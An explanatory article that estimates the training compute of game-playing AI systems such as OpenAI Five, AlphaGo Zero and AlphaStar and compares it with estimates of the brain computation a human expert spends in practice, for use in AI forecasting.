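# Training compute of game-playing and other narrow AI systems compared with human learning

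## What is being compared, and why

Some AI systems have reached expert skill at games that people spend years learning. Engineers can count the arithmetic operations used to train such a system, and researchers can estimate, much more roughly, how much computation a human brain performs over years of practice. Dividing the machine's figure by the human's gives a measure of how efficiently machines learn compared with people. Forecasters have used such comparisons to judge how much computation more general AI would need.

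In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base. On 13 April 2019, OpenAI's system OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, OG, by two games to nil. OpenAI (2019) put the system's experience at about 45,000 years of play, which it accumulated in ten months by running many games at once. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) gives its training compute as 770 petaflop/s-days, plus or minus 50.

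Topias Taavitsainen, who plays as Topson, was one of OG's five champions. He first played the original Dota at the age of eight, as he told Sillis in *Meet the real Topson in the latest episode of Esports Unfold*, and played at most one or two games a day because he had eleven siblings and the household had one or two computers. Dota 2 became his main game after its release in 2011. In the summer of 2017 he left culinary school and began playing ten hours a day, sometimes twelve, and a year later he won his first world championship. BGR's *AI Bots From A Lab Backed By Elon Musk Trained For Thousands Of Lifetimes* reports that Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, assumed it takes at least 12,000 hours to turn professional, while PCGamesInsider.biz reports that he said up to 20,000.

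### How a machine learns a game

A neural network turns input numbers into output numbers by multiplying and adding many times over. The output depends on the network's parameters, the adjustable numbers it multiplies by. OpenAI Five's network has about 159 million parameters. At each step it takes in some 16,000 values describing the state of the game, such as the position and health of each unit, and returns an action. It does this about seven and a half times a second, or roughly 20,000 times in a 45-minute game.

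Training adjusts the parameters a little at a time until the outputs are good. In the simplest case, which Karnofsky describes in *Forecasting transformative AI*, developers show a network a million photographs, each labelled "dog" or "cat", and after each one adjust its parameters slightly towards the right answer. Games have no such labels, because nobody can mark every one of 20,000 moves as right or wrong. Reinforcement learning instead gives the system a numerical reward as it acts, and adjusts the parameters so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. OpenAI Five's reward depended on winning, but also on smaller events along the way, such as collecting resources or losing a character, and Berner and colleagues found these extra signals important for success. The network's heroes wandered the map at random at the start of training, but according to Brockman, basic skills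 appeared within hours.

A learner also needs opponents. In self-play, the system plays against versions of itself. OpenAI Five played its latest version in 80% of training games and older versions in the other 20%. It needed no records of human matches, its opponents improved as it did, and only the number of available computers limited how much it could play. But OpenAI observed that its methods needed "massive amounts of experience", which can be impractical outside a game or simulation.

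Some systems use tree search, exploring possible moves, the likely replies, and the replies to those before choosing a move. A position in Go has around 250 legal moves, so a program cannot follow every branch. The common method, Monte Carlo tree search, explores a promising sample of branches instead. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system from the AI company DeepMind, searched this way during training too, to produce better games to learn from. OpenAI Five did not search at all, as The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) noted. A system that searches runs its network many times for each move, so two systems can play the same number of games but use very different amounts of compute.

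Training compute includes both the arithmetic of playing the games and the arithmetic of working out from them how to change each parameter.

### Amounts and rates of computation

The unit of computation here is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication. FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, measures a rate. The two are easy to confuse, partly because many writers use "FLOPS" for both. A slow computer can perform the same amount of computation as a fast one if it runs for longer.

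A petaflop/s-day is an amount, in spite of its name. It is what a machine computes if it keeps up 10^15 operations per second for a day:

10^15 FLOP/s × 86,400 s = 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP

OpenAI Five's 770 petaflop/s-days therefore come to about 6.7 × 10^22 FLOP. People usually describe numbers this large in orders of magnitude, meaning factors of ten.

Brains do not perform floating-point operations, so comparing human learning with AI training requires an estimate of the brain's compute rate. This is the number of FLOP/s that would be enough for a computer to perform the brain's tasks as well as the brain does. A common central value is 10^15 FLOP/s, though published estimates range from orders of magnitude lower to orders of magnitude higher. At 10^15 FLOP/s, an hour of practice comes to 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP.

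The comparison is then a single division:

compute ratio = C / (B × T)

The comparison is the ratio C / (B × T), where C is the machine's training compute in FLOP, B is the brain's compute rate in FLOP/s, and T is the number of seconds that count as learning. The ratio has no units. A ratio of 100 means that the machine used 100 times as much computation as the brain did to reach the same skill.

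The three inputs differ in reliability. C is known fairly closely for a well-documented system, because engineers keep logs. B could be wrong by a factor of a hundred or more, and a brain rate ten times lower makes the ratio ten times higher. T depends as much on a decision about what to count as on a measurement. It could cover only the hours a person spends on the game, or it could also include childhood, when the same brain was learning to see, plan and cooperate with other people.

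Multiplying hours of play by the brain's rate of computation makes more sense as a measure of human learning if hours predict skill, and there is some evidence that they do. Röhlcke, Bäcklund and colleagues (2018), in *Time on task matters most in video game expertise*, surveyed 304 experienced Dota 2 players, who had played an average of about 2,760 matches each, or some 1,840 hours at roughly 40 minutes a match. The number of matches predicted a player's rating far better than anything else they measured (a standardised coefficient of 0.73, against 0.10 for perseverance), and working memory made no detectable difference. The survey cannot prove that practice produced the skill, since people who are good at a game may simply play more of it. The players were also keen amateurs, not professionals.

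### Why forecasters want the ratio

Earlier forecasters, among them Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, estimated how fast a computer must be to match a brain and asked when such computers would arrive. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, objects in its work on brain computation that hardware able to run an AI system is not enough, because someone must also train the system, which means running it a great many times. AlphaGo Zero, for example, trained on about five million games. A forecaster therefore needs to estimate the total computation used in training as well as the speed needed to match a brain.

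Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, proposed several such amounts as milestones. One was the computation needed to simulate a human brain through eighteen years of childhood. An AI with that much computation, similar data and built-in knowledge, and an equally efficient way of learning should be able to learn what an eighteen-year-old has learned. But AI systems of the time learned more slowly than people, so Carey added a second milestone, which replaces the eighteen years with the playing time AlphaGo Zero needed to become superhuman, 2.5 million games (about 285 years at an hour a game). He was unsure whether this was too high or too low. General intelligence might take more examples than Go, but AlphaGo Zero had started with no prior knowledge, and the original AlphaGo, which learned partly from human games, had needed about a tenth as many games. He suggested comparing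 sample efficiency (how little experience a learner needs to reach a given skill) across problems that AI had already solved, and extrapolating from there.

The most detailed attempt came two years later, in Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution's, and when a developer could afford it. Nobody had trained such a system, so she looked to biology for reference points. She considered six hypotheses about the computation required. Under the evolution anchor, it is close to the computation done by all animal brains over the course of evolution. Under the lifetime anchor, it is close to that done by one human brain between birth and adulthood. The other four put it close to the computation needed to train a roughly brain-sized model. In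 the genome anchor, that model has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. In the three neural network anchors (short-, medium- and long-horizon), it has as many parameters as a typical neural network of that size.

"Horizon" here refers to the effective horizon, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. Guessing the next word of a sentence gives an answer almost at once. Running a company might not give one for years. For the neural network anchors Cotra multiplies three terms:

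training FLOP = F × H × KP^α

F is the computation the model performs per subjective second, which is the time it takes to process as much data as a person would in one second. H is the effective horizon in subjective seconds. The last term is the number of horizons' worth of data needed to train a model with P parameters, where K and α are constants she estimated from theory and existing models. H was her largest source of uncertainty, and she thought anything from one second to several years was plausible. The resulting medians range from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP.

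The lifetime anchor needs none of this machinery. Suppose, with Cotra, that a person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to go from infancy to peak productivity, and that the brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s throughout. Then:

10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 s = 10^24 FLOP

This figure is B × T, the denominator of the compute ratio, with T covering a whole upbringing instead of a course of practice. It rests on the large assumption that machines learn about as efficiently as people do, but assumes nothing about the size of the model, its data or its horizon. The compute ratio measures that relative efficiency directly. If machines typically need a hundred times the brain's computation to learn the same thing, the natural correction is to multiply 10^24 by a hundred. Cotra adjusted the figure upwards, and even then gave the hypothesis only 5% of the weight in her forecast, according to a summary by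 the research group Epoch AI.

Her evidence for comparing machines with brains was fairly indirect. In a comment that Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422* relayed in early 2026, David Schneider-Joseph pointed out that her general estimate of how far machines lag behind the brain relied on analogies, such as comparing dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. He argued that most of those comparisons had little to do with the state of learning algorithms in 2020 and would have produced much the same answer twenty years earlier or later. That seems right, and it is a good reason to look at cases where a machine and a person have learned the same task.

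How much computation general AI would require is still disputed. In February 2026, Scott Alexander judged in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that Cotra's approach had largely held up, and that her median date, in the 2050s, was too late mainly because she had underestimated progress in algorithms. He thought the choice of anchor hardly mattered because the high and low ones cancelled out. A reply, *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, argues that estimating the computation needed for general AI is the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Better figures for algorithmic progress cannot settle that disagreement, because they help estimate how quickly developers are approaching the required amount of computation, not what that amount is.

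Narrow systems, which do one kind of task, can be compared with people more directly, because a match between a trained system and a trained person shows whether they reached the same level. Such matches have been played in Dota 2 and Go, but there is no equivalent for a whole working life. OpenAI Five also later won 99.4% of 7,257 games against members of the public. The comparison is still imperfect, because a professional player such as Topson had to learn more than OpenAI Five did. The system played with 17 of the game's 117 heroes, followed hand-written rules when buying items, and received the state of the game as tables of numbers, whereas a person has to read a screen.

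The first question is how large the compute ratio is for systems like OpenAI Five and AlphaGo Zero. The second is whether a ratio from a game, which has a clear score and allows unlimited practice, applies to the broader tasks that transformative AI would have to learn.

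## How much computation the game-playing systems used

Developers rarely publish the training compute of their systems, so outsiders must reconstruct most figures from papers and announcements. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which charted the growth of the largest training runs since 2012, relied on two methods that estimators still use: counting the operations that training required, and calculating how many operations the chips could have performed while they were running.

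### Counting operations

A forward pass is one run of a neural network from input to output. Each connection in the network costs two FLOP, one for a multiplication and one for an addition. During training a backward pass follows, which starts from the error in the output and works back through the layers to find how each parameter should change. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains why this takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. At each layer the computer has to calculate one set of corrections for the parameters and another for the inputs that came from the layer before, and each of these costs about as much as the forward pass did. The two passes together therefore cost as much as three forward passes:

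training FLOP = 3 × FLOP per forward pass × number of examples processed

An example that the network sees ten times counts ten times.

DeepMind built DQN (deep Q-network) in 2013 to play Atari console games. It is small enough that its training compute can be worked out by hand. The network took in the screen and estimated how much reward each action would eventually bring. It learned from 32 moments at a time, drawn from a store of its own past play. Berner and colleagues credit this approach with superhuman performance on Atari games.

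OpenAI counted the multiply-and-add steps in each of the network's three main layers:

- first layer: 20 × 20 × 3 × 16 × 8 × 8 ≈ 1.23 million
- second layer: 9 × 9 × 16 × 32 × 4 × 4 ≈ 0.66 million
- third layer: 9 × 9 × 32 × 256 ≈ 0.66 million

In the first layer, for instance, 16 filters each examine a patch of 8 by 8 pixels, with three values per pixel, at 20 × 20 positions on the screen. The total is about 2.55 million steps, at two FLOP each. Training made five million updates with 32 examples in each, so the whole run comes to:

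2.55 × 10^6 × 2 × 3 × 32 × 5 × 10^6 ≈ 2.4 × 10^15 FLOP

OpenAI's rounding gives 2.3 × 10^15, and Epoch AI's database lists 2.8 × 10^15. Differences of that size are too small to matter here. The count leaves out the forward passes that DQN made to choose its moves while playing. Including them would change the total little, because each move took only one forward pass, while an update used as much computation as 96 (32 examples at three each).

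### Counting chips, and three figures for AlphaStar

Counting operations requires a full description of the network and of how many examples it processed. If a developer has published only the hardware and the training time, an estimator can use those:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × seconds × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that it achieves in practice. It falls well short of 1, mainly because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. OpenAI usually assumed 33% for GPUs, the processors that train most neural networks, and 17% for ordinary CPUs. Epoch AI observed between 30% and 75% in its experiments on single GPUs, and its *Estimation* describes 30–50% as typical of large runs.

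Counting operations and estimating from the hardware usually give fairly similar results where both are possible. For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, OpenAI got 0.0054 petaflop/s-days by counting operations and 0.0058 from the hardware. For a Google project that searched automatically for good network designs, the two estimates were 22 and 31 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI aimed only to be accurate within a factor of two or three.

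Estimates can be much further off when the published description is ambiguous, as happened with AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for StarCraft II. In this strategy game, players build an economy and an army in real time. AlphaStar trained in a league of agents that played one another. Some trained to win in general, while others, called exploiters, trained to find weaknesses in particular opponents. Unlike OpenAI Five, AlphaStar also used records of human games, for example to guide the order in which it put up buildings. It reached Grandmaster, the top rank on the game's public ladder, by playing people online.

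According to DeepMind's published description, twelve agents were learning in the league: three main agents, one for each of the game's three races, and nine exploiters. Each used 32 third-generation TPUs, which are Google's own chips for neural networks, for 44 days. alexlyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, a post on the forum LessWrong, took the speed of a TPU to be 420 teraflop/s (4.2 × 10^14 FLOP/s), assumed 33% utilisation, and got:

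12 × 32 × 4.2 × 10^14 × (44 × 86,400) × 0.33 ≈ 2.0 × 10^23 FLOP

A reader objected that an earlier calculation had produced 2.4 × 10^24, twelve times as much. That calculation relied on DeepMind's first announcement of AlphaStar, which described a league that ran for 14 days with 16 TPUs per agent and included a graph showing about 600 agents by the end. It halved the total because the league had grown gradually, and it assumed the chips ran at peak speed.

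alexlyzhov replied that most of the 600 were probably frozen copies. New agents branched off from existing ones and soon played far better than their predecessors, which suggests that the older agents had stopped learning and stayed in the league only as opponents. On this reading, 600 agents never trained at the same time, and the earlier calculation charged each of them for chips it was not using. I find no better reading of the announcement, and the later description of the league supports it, since it has twelve learning agents producing some 900 saved versions. The two calculations do concern different versions of AlphaStar, but that cannot explain the gap. The later version had trained for longer, so it should have the higher figure.

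The estimate of 2 × 10^23 FLOP was also too high. Robi Rahman pointed out in a comment on alexlyzhov's post that it applied the speed of a whole TPU board, 420 teraflop/s, to each of DeepMind's 32 TPUs per agent, which were single chips. A board carries four chips, so dividing by four gives about 5 × 10^22 FLOP. Rahman's own figure is 6 × 10^22.

The highest of the three published estimates is thus forty times the lowest, although none contains an arithmetic error. Epoch AI's database currently lists 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, based on 384 chips (32 for each of twelve agents), which matches Rahman's hardware figure. Over 44 days, however, that total implies that each chip averaged about 75 teraflop/s, or some 70% of its peak, which would be unusually high for a run of this kind. A figure between 6 × 10^22 and 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP seems reasonable.

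### The Go programs, and where their computation went

AlphaGo, DeepMind's first Go program, studied 30 million moves by expert human players and then improved through months of self-play, according to the Queensland Brain Institute's *Google AlphaGo Zero masters the game in three days*. AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the Korean master Lee Sedol in four games out of five in 2016, used 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP in training, by Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI grades its estimates as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 31, at 90% confidence. A factor of 10 seems a safer allowance than 3 here, because the system learned in several stages over several months.

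AlphaGo Zero started from the rules alone. Its network looks at a position and produces a probability for each possible move, together with a forecast of who will win. Before each move in self-play, the program uses the network to guide a tree search, which tends to find better moves than the network would pick at first sight. Training then pulls the network's probabilities towards the moves that the search preferred, and its forecast towards the actual result of the game. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, express this as a quantity to minimise:

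(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Here v is the predicted result and z is the actual result (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss). The move probabilities are p from the network and π from the search. The last term penalizes large values of the parameters, θ.

DeepMind trained two versions of AlphaGo Zero. One played 4.9 million games in three days and became strong enough to beat AlphaGo Lee. The other, with a network twice as deep, trained for 40 days and played 29 million games, a figure that *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* quotes from DeepMind's paper. Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help* reports that this version overtook AlphaGo Master after 21 days, which had beaten 60 top players online and Ke Jie, then the best player in the world. DeepMind (2017) gave its final rating as over 5,000 on the Elo scale, which measures playing strength in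 chess and Go. The evidence that AlphaGo Zero was superhuman comes from its games against programs that had beaten people.

OpenAI's chart puts AlphaGo Zero at roughly 1,860 petaflop/s-days:

1,860 × 8.64 × 10^19 ≈ 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP

The headline figure of the same analysis, a 300,000-fold increase from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, implies a similar total of about 1,700 petaflop/s-days. A total this large fits the 40-day run. The three-day run played about a sixth as many games with a network half as deep, so it should have taken about a twelfth of the computation, or 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Both figures are uncertain because DeepMind did not report how many machines played the games. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* estimates that the three-day run used 1,595 machines with four TPUs each.

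AlphaZero applied the same method to Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), with a separate training run for each. The Go run took 34 hours and 21 million games, and the chess run took nine hours and 44 million games. All its tests were against other programs. In matches of 100 games, it lost none to the chess program Stockfish and eight to the shogi program Elmo, and it beat the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40.

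Silver and colleagues describe AlphaZero's training in enough detail to show where the computation went. They used 5,000 TPUs to play the games and only 64, of a newer generation, to update the network. Each move in self-play involved 800 simulations, and a simulation normally needs one forward pass to evaluate the position it reaches. If a game of Go lasts about 150 moves, self-play required:

21 × 10^6 games × 150 moves × 800 ≈ 2.5 × 10^12 forward passes

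The updates used 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions, and each position cost the equivalent of three forward passes:

700,000 × 4,096 × 3 ≈ 8.6 × 10^9 forward passes

By this reckoning, playing the games took about 300 times as much computation as learning from them.

The split between self-play and updates probably explains the largest disagreement among the published figures. Epoch AI's database now gives AlphaGo Zero 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, about 250 times less than OpenAI's estimate, and AlphaZero 1.1 × 10^20. Epoch AI's earlier figure for AlphaGo Zero was much higher. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024), its survey of the largest training runs, listed AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero as the first two systems to exceed 10^23 FLOP. The current entries are about as large as one would expect if they covered only the updates. That is an inference, but it fits the definition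 that accompanies the database in Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, according to which Epoch AI calculates missing values from "GPU-hours or backpropagation gradient updates".

The higher figure is the right one for a comparison with people, because human learning compute covers every second a player spends at the board, including the time spent thinking about the next move. AlphaGo Zero's search corresponds to that thinking, and it also produced the moves from which the network learned. Using the lower figure would make AlphaGo Zero look 250 times more efficient without any change in how it learned. It would also suggest that AlphaGo Zero needed less computation than AlphaGo Lee, when the two entries may cover different things. Multiplying AlphaZero's entry by the ratio of 300 gives roughly 3 × 10^22 FLOP, assuming the entry refers to the Go run.

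### OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five is the best documented of these systems because its developers, Berner and colleagues, published their own figure of 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days, or about (6.7 ± 0.4) × 10^22 FLOP. They divided the run into segments, measured the arithmetic per update on each GPU with a software tool, and multiplied by the number of GPUs and updates.

A rougher estimate, based on the number of training updates, gives between 2 × 10^22 and 7 × 10^22 FLOP, with the published figure near the top of that range. By April 2019 the system had made about seven million updates, each using between one and three million time steps of play. Five copies of the network, one for each hero, processed every step. The estimate uses six FLOP per parameter (two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass) and allows for a smaller network during the first two months.

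The 770 petaflop/s-days cover only the updates, which Berner and colleagues warn were a fairly small part of the whole budget. The GPUs that performed the updates accounted for about 30% of the cost. About as many GPUs ran the network during self-play, and the CPUs running the game accounted for another 30% of the cost. The rest went on overheads such as testing.

Spending is a poor guide to the number of operations, however. OpenAI Five used each moment of play in about one update, which took as much computation as three forward passes, while playing that moment took one. Self-play should therefore have added about a third to the computation, for a total near 9 × 10^22 FLOP. The total would be double the published figure, at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, if the GPUs that ran the games had the same utilisation as those that did the updates. Their utilisation was probably lower, because they processed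 data in much smaller batches. Leaving out self-play changes the result by a factor of two at most, compared with about 300 for AlphaZero. The difference is smaller because OpenAI Five did not search, so it needed one forward pass per action, while AlphaZero needed 800.

| System | Training compute (FLOP) | Source | Epoch AI's entry | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (Atari) | 2.3 × 10^15 | OpenAI | 2.8 × 10^15 | Factor of 2–3 |
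| AlphaGo Lee | 1.9 × 10^21 | Epoch AI | 1.9 × 10^21 | Perhaps a factor of 10 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 1.6 × 10^23 | OpenAI | 6.5 × 10^20, probably updates only | Factor of 2–3 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | about 1.3 × 10^22 | Scaled down from the 40-day run | None | Perhaps a factor of 5 |
| AlphaZero (Go) | about 3 × 10^22 | Scaled up from Epoch AI's entry | 1.1 × 10^20, probably updates only | Perhaps a factor of 5 |
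| OpenAI Five | 6.7 × 10^22 for updates; about 9 × 10^22 with self-play | Berner and colleagues | 6.7 × 10^22 | About 6% for updates; up to a factor of 2 for the total |
| AlphaStar | 6 × 10^22 | Rahman, on alexlyzhov's post | 1.1 × 10^23 | Factor of 2–3 |

### What stays outside the totals

None of these figures includes failed runs or preliminary experiments. AI researchers traditionally count only the final training run, mainly because it is much easier to measure. This can understate the compute used to develop a system. For example, AlphaZero reused search settings that DeepMind had tuned for AlphaGo Zero by automated trial and error, and neither system's total includes the compute used for that tuning. The figures also exclude earlier systems from the same project. Epoch AI separately lists OpenAI's previous Dota program, which played one against one, at 6.0 × 10^20 FLOP, less than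 1% of OpenAI Five's figure. Nobody has published a comparable number for the failed experiments.

OpenAI Five's final training run is hard to define because the game and the network kept changing during development. To avoid restarting training each time, OpenAI used a technique it called surgery, which transfers what a network has learned into an altered network or a new version of the game. It did this more than twenty times in ten months. The 770 petaflop/s-days cover all the training after the last fresh start, including months of practice on outdated versions of Dota 2. If OpenAI had restarted halfway through, it would have used the same amount of computation, but the count would have excluded everything before the restart. For this reason, Berner and colleagues advise taking the number "with a large grain of salt".

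OpenAI also measured how much compute the changes made during OpenAI Five's training had added. After the match against OG, it trained a new system, Rerun, from scratch with the final network and the final version of the game. Rerun's parameter updates took 150 ± 5 petaflop/s-days (1.3 × 10^22 FLOP), a fifth of what OpenAI Five had used, yet Rerun won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five's final version. Rerun is the better measure of the compute needed to learn the game with this method, but the team could use so little only because it had already learned from the longer run which settings and design to use.

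The totals also leave out the computation that runs the game. This is trivial in Go, where a program only has to place a stone and remove any captured ones. Dota 2 has hundreds of thousands of lines of game logic, and simulating it took nearly a third of OpenAI's spending. Leaving it out still makes sense in a comparison with people, because the game engine is the player's environment, and an estimate of a person's brain computation wouldn't include the computer running the match. But the operations AlphaZero uses to work out what would follow from a move belong in the total, because human players do the same thing in their heads.

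OpenAI Five also did not have to process screen images. Rendering every frame as an image would have multiplied the project's computation many times over. An estimate of human learning based on hours of play, by contrast, includes the computation used for vision.

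## How much computation a human expert spends learning

The total computation a human expert uses to learn is the brain's compute rate multiplied by the time spent learning. Both numbers have to come from indirect evidence because nobody records what a brain computes.

### Four ways to estimate the brain's compute rate

The central value of 10^15 FLOP/s comes from Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy after consulting more than 30 experts. It is an estimate of a rate that would be enough with the right software, not of the minimum needed. Carlsmith compares it to planning a brick bridge by counting the bricks in the only known bridge over the river. That number of bricks is enough, but far fewer might also work.

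The method he gives most weight starts from the brain's mechanisms. The brain has about 100 billion neurons, cells that send one another brief electrical pulses called spikes. A spike passes to another neuron through a junction called a synapse, and makes that neuron slightly more or less likely to fire a spike of its own. Carlsmith multiplies the number of synapses by the number of spikes that reach each one per second, and by the arithmetic needed to represent one arrival:

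(10^14 to 10^15 synapses) × (0.1 to 1 spikes per second) × (1 to 100 FLOP) = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

One FLOP is enough if only the strength of the spike's effect on the receiving neuron matters, because a computer can represent that by adding two numbers. The higher figure of 100 allows for complications, such as the way a synapse's effect rises and fades over several milliseconds, for which the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOP. The spike rate is lower than many earlier estimates, some of which used 100 per second. Carlsmith relies on a calculation by Peter Lennie, who found that an average of only 1.8 spikes per second in each neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

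A model of the brain would also have to compute when each neuron fires. Depending on the level of detail, this takes between 100 and a million FLOP/s per neuron, which again gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith allows up to another 100 FLOP per spike arrival for changes in synapses during learning. He expects other kinds of signal, such as slowly diffusing chemicals, to add little, because most of them are slower, rarer or less precisely targeted. The match between these ranges is not independent confirmation, since he began with one FLOP per arrival and added a margin for everything else.

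His estimate depends a good deal on counting only the spikes that arrive. If a computer had to update every synapse every millisecond, whether or not a spike had reached it, even one FLOP per update would require 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s.

Another approach is to take a program that does part of the brain's work and scale up. EfficientNet-B2, an image classifier, uses about 10^9 FLOP to sort a picture into one of 1,000 categories, with something like human accuracy. People can recognise about ten images a second, so keeping pace with them takes 10^10 FLOP/s. In his middle case, Carlsmith supposes that this job occupies 1% of the visual cortex, which contains between 1% and 10% of the brain's neurons. He also supposes that doing it as well as the brain does would take 100 times as much computation as the classifier uses. For the whole brain, that implies:

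10^10 × 100 ÷ (1% of 1–10%) = 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s

Carlsmith calls his values for these two assumptions "very made-up", but they would have to be badly wrong to change the conclusion. Even if the job occupied only 1% of the primary visual cortex, a much smaller area, and needed 1,000 times the classifier's computation, the result would be around 10^17. Estimates based on the retina are less consistent. Moravec's calculation gives 10^14 for the whole brain, while neural networks that predict the output of retinal cells suggest higher figures, which Carlsmith treats as weak evidence that his range is too low.

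Physics provides a much looser limit. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, which is enough for

20 ÷ (3 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 erasures per second

Conventional computers erase bits with every operation, so an ideal one running on the brain's power supply could perform at most about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, or 10^21 if it used 8-bit numbers. Today's circuit designs would lower the limit to about 10^19. These are not strict upper limits on what the brain's tasks require, because the brain may not use operations of this kind, and in theory a computation needs very few erasures. But several experts Carlsmith consulted were confident that the true requirement is far below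 the limit.

The last method uses the speed at which the brain moves information. AI Impacts, a research group, estimated that signals cross 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 connections in the brain each second. The few computers it examined handled about 1.7 billion such crossings per second for every 10^12 FLOP/s of computing speed. If the brain had the same ratio, its computing speed would be 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith reports this result but did not check it.

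He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that the brain's tasks require more than 10^21 FLOP/s. These are one researcher's judgements, and the brain is poorly understood. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but by 2020 nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm in a wide range of situations. Better recordings of neurons might not be enough to solve this problem. Jonas and Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor, in which they could observe every signal, and could not work out how it processed information.

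### Why one estimate is 100,000 times higher

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimate that the brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s. They start from figures of 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s and multiply by about 1,000 because real neurons are far more complex than the units of an artificial network. They multiply by another 100 because a neuron can fire about 100 times a second, and in their view it computes each time it could fire, even if it stays silent. They compare counting only the spikes to measuring the size of a computer file by counting only the 1s.

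Their main evidence for the first correction is an experiment by Beniaguev and colleagues, who trained an artificial network to predict the output of one neuron from the cortex, millisecond by millisecond. The neuron was itself a detailed computer model, not a living cell. A good prediction took a network of seven layers with 128 channels each, which by Carlsmith's count performs about ten million multiply-and-add steps for each simulated millisecond. With two FLOP per step, 1,000 milliseconds in a second and 10^11 neurons:

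10^7 × 2 × 1,000 × 10^11 = 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s

The network recalculates its output every millisecond, so this figure already accounts for both corrections that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders make. Their estimate therefore depends heavily on a single experiment.

Carlsmith discussed the same experiment and gave it little weight. Beniaguev and colleagues thought a smaller network would probably be enough, and when they removed one type of receptor current from their model neuron, a single hidden layer of 128 units was sufficient. Predicting a system's behavior can also take far more computation than the system itself could usefully perform, as when a supercomputer forecasts a hurricane.

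The objection about silent neurons applies only partly to Carlsmith's estimate. His allowance for firing covers recalculating the state of every neuron many times a second, up to 10,000 times in the most detailed version. He counts by spikes only at the synapses, where the objection has some merit.

The lower figure seems better for comparing how people and machines learn. The comparison depends on how much computation would be enough to play Go as well as a person, which may be much less than it takes to simulate the brain cells of a person playing it. The estimate from image recognition depends only on performance, and its middle case gives 10^15 to 10^16. However, a true value of 10^17 would not be surprising, and it would make every human total given below a hundred times larger.

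Forecasters still use the central figure. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, starts from Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, or about 3 × 10^22 FLOP a year, to estimate the compute needed to run an AI on the hardest tasks people do. It then raises this to 10^24 FLOP a year, on the grounds that the brain is known to be highly efficient, and allows for an error of two orders of magnitude in either direction. The increase accounts for machines being less efficient than the brain, so it isn't a new estimate of the brain's own computation.

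### How long experts practise

Chess has some of the best data on practice, because players have numerical ratings and federations keep old rating lists. In 1973 Simon and Chase estimated that a chess master has spent between 10,000 and 50,000 hours playing or studying. Gobet and Campitelli (2007), in *The Role of Domain-Specific Practice, Handedness and Starting Age in Chess*, tested this with a questionnaire completed by 104 Argentine players, who ranged from weak amateurs to grandmasters. For each year, players reported how many hours a week they had studied alone and how many they had studied or played with others. Gobet and Campitelli multiplied these figures by 52 to get yearly totals and used the rating lists to find when players had reached 2200 points, the usual threshold for a master.

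For the 34 players with the necessary data, the average was 11,053 hours, with a standard deviation of 5,538. At 10^15 FLOP/s, the results convert as follows:

- fastest player, 3,016 hours: 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP
- average, 11,053 hours: 4.0 × 10^22 FLOP
- slowest player, 23,608 hours: 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP

The eightfold difference between players is small compared with Carlsmith's range for the brain's rate of computation, which covers a factor of 10,000. The individual figures are also rough, because the players were recalling their habits from years earlier. The average includes only players who became masters, and some others in the sample had put in more than 25,000 hours without reaching that level.

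Masters are well below the best players in the world. The international masters in the sample, who are one title below grandmaster, had practised for an average of 27,929 hours by the time of the survey, which corresponds to about 10^23 FLOP. None of the three grandmasters answered the question about practice hours.

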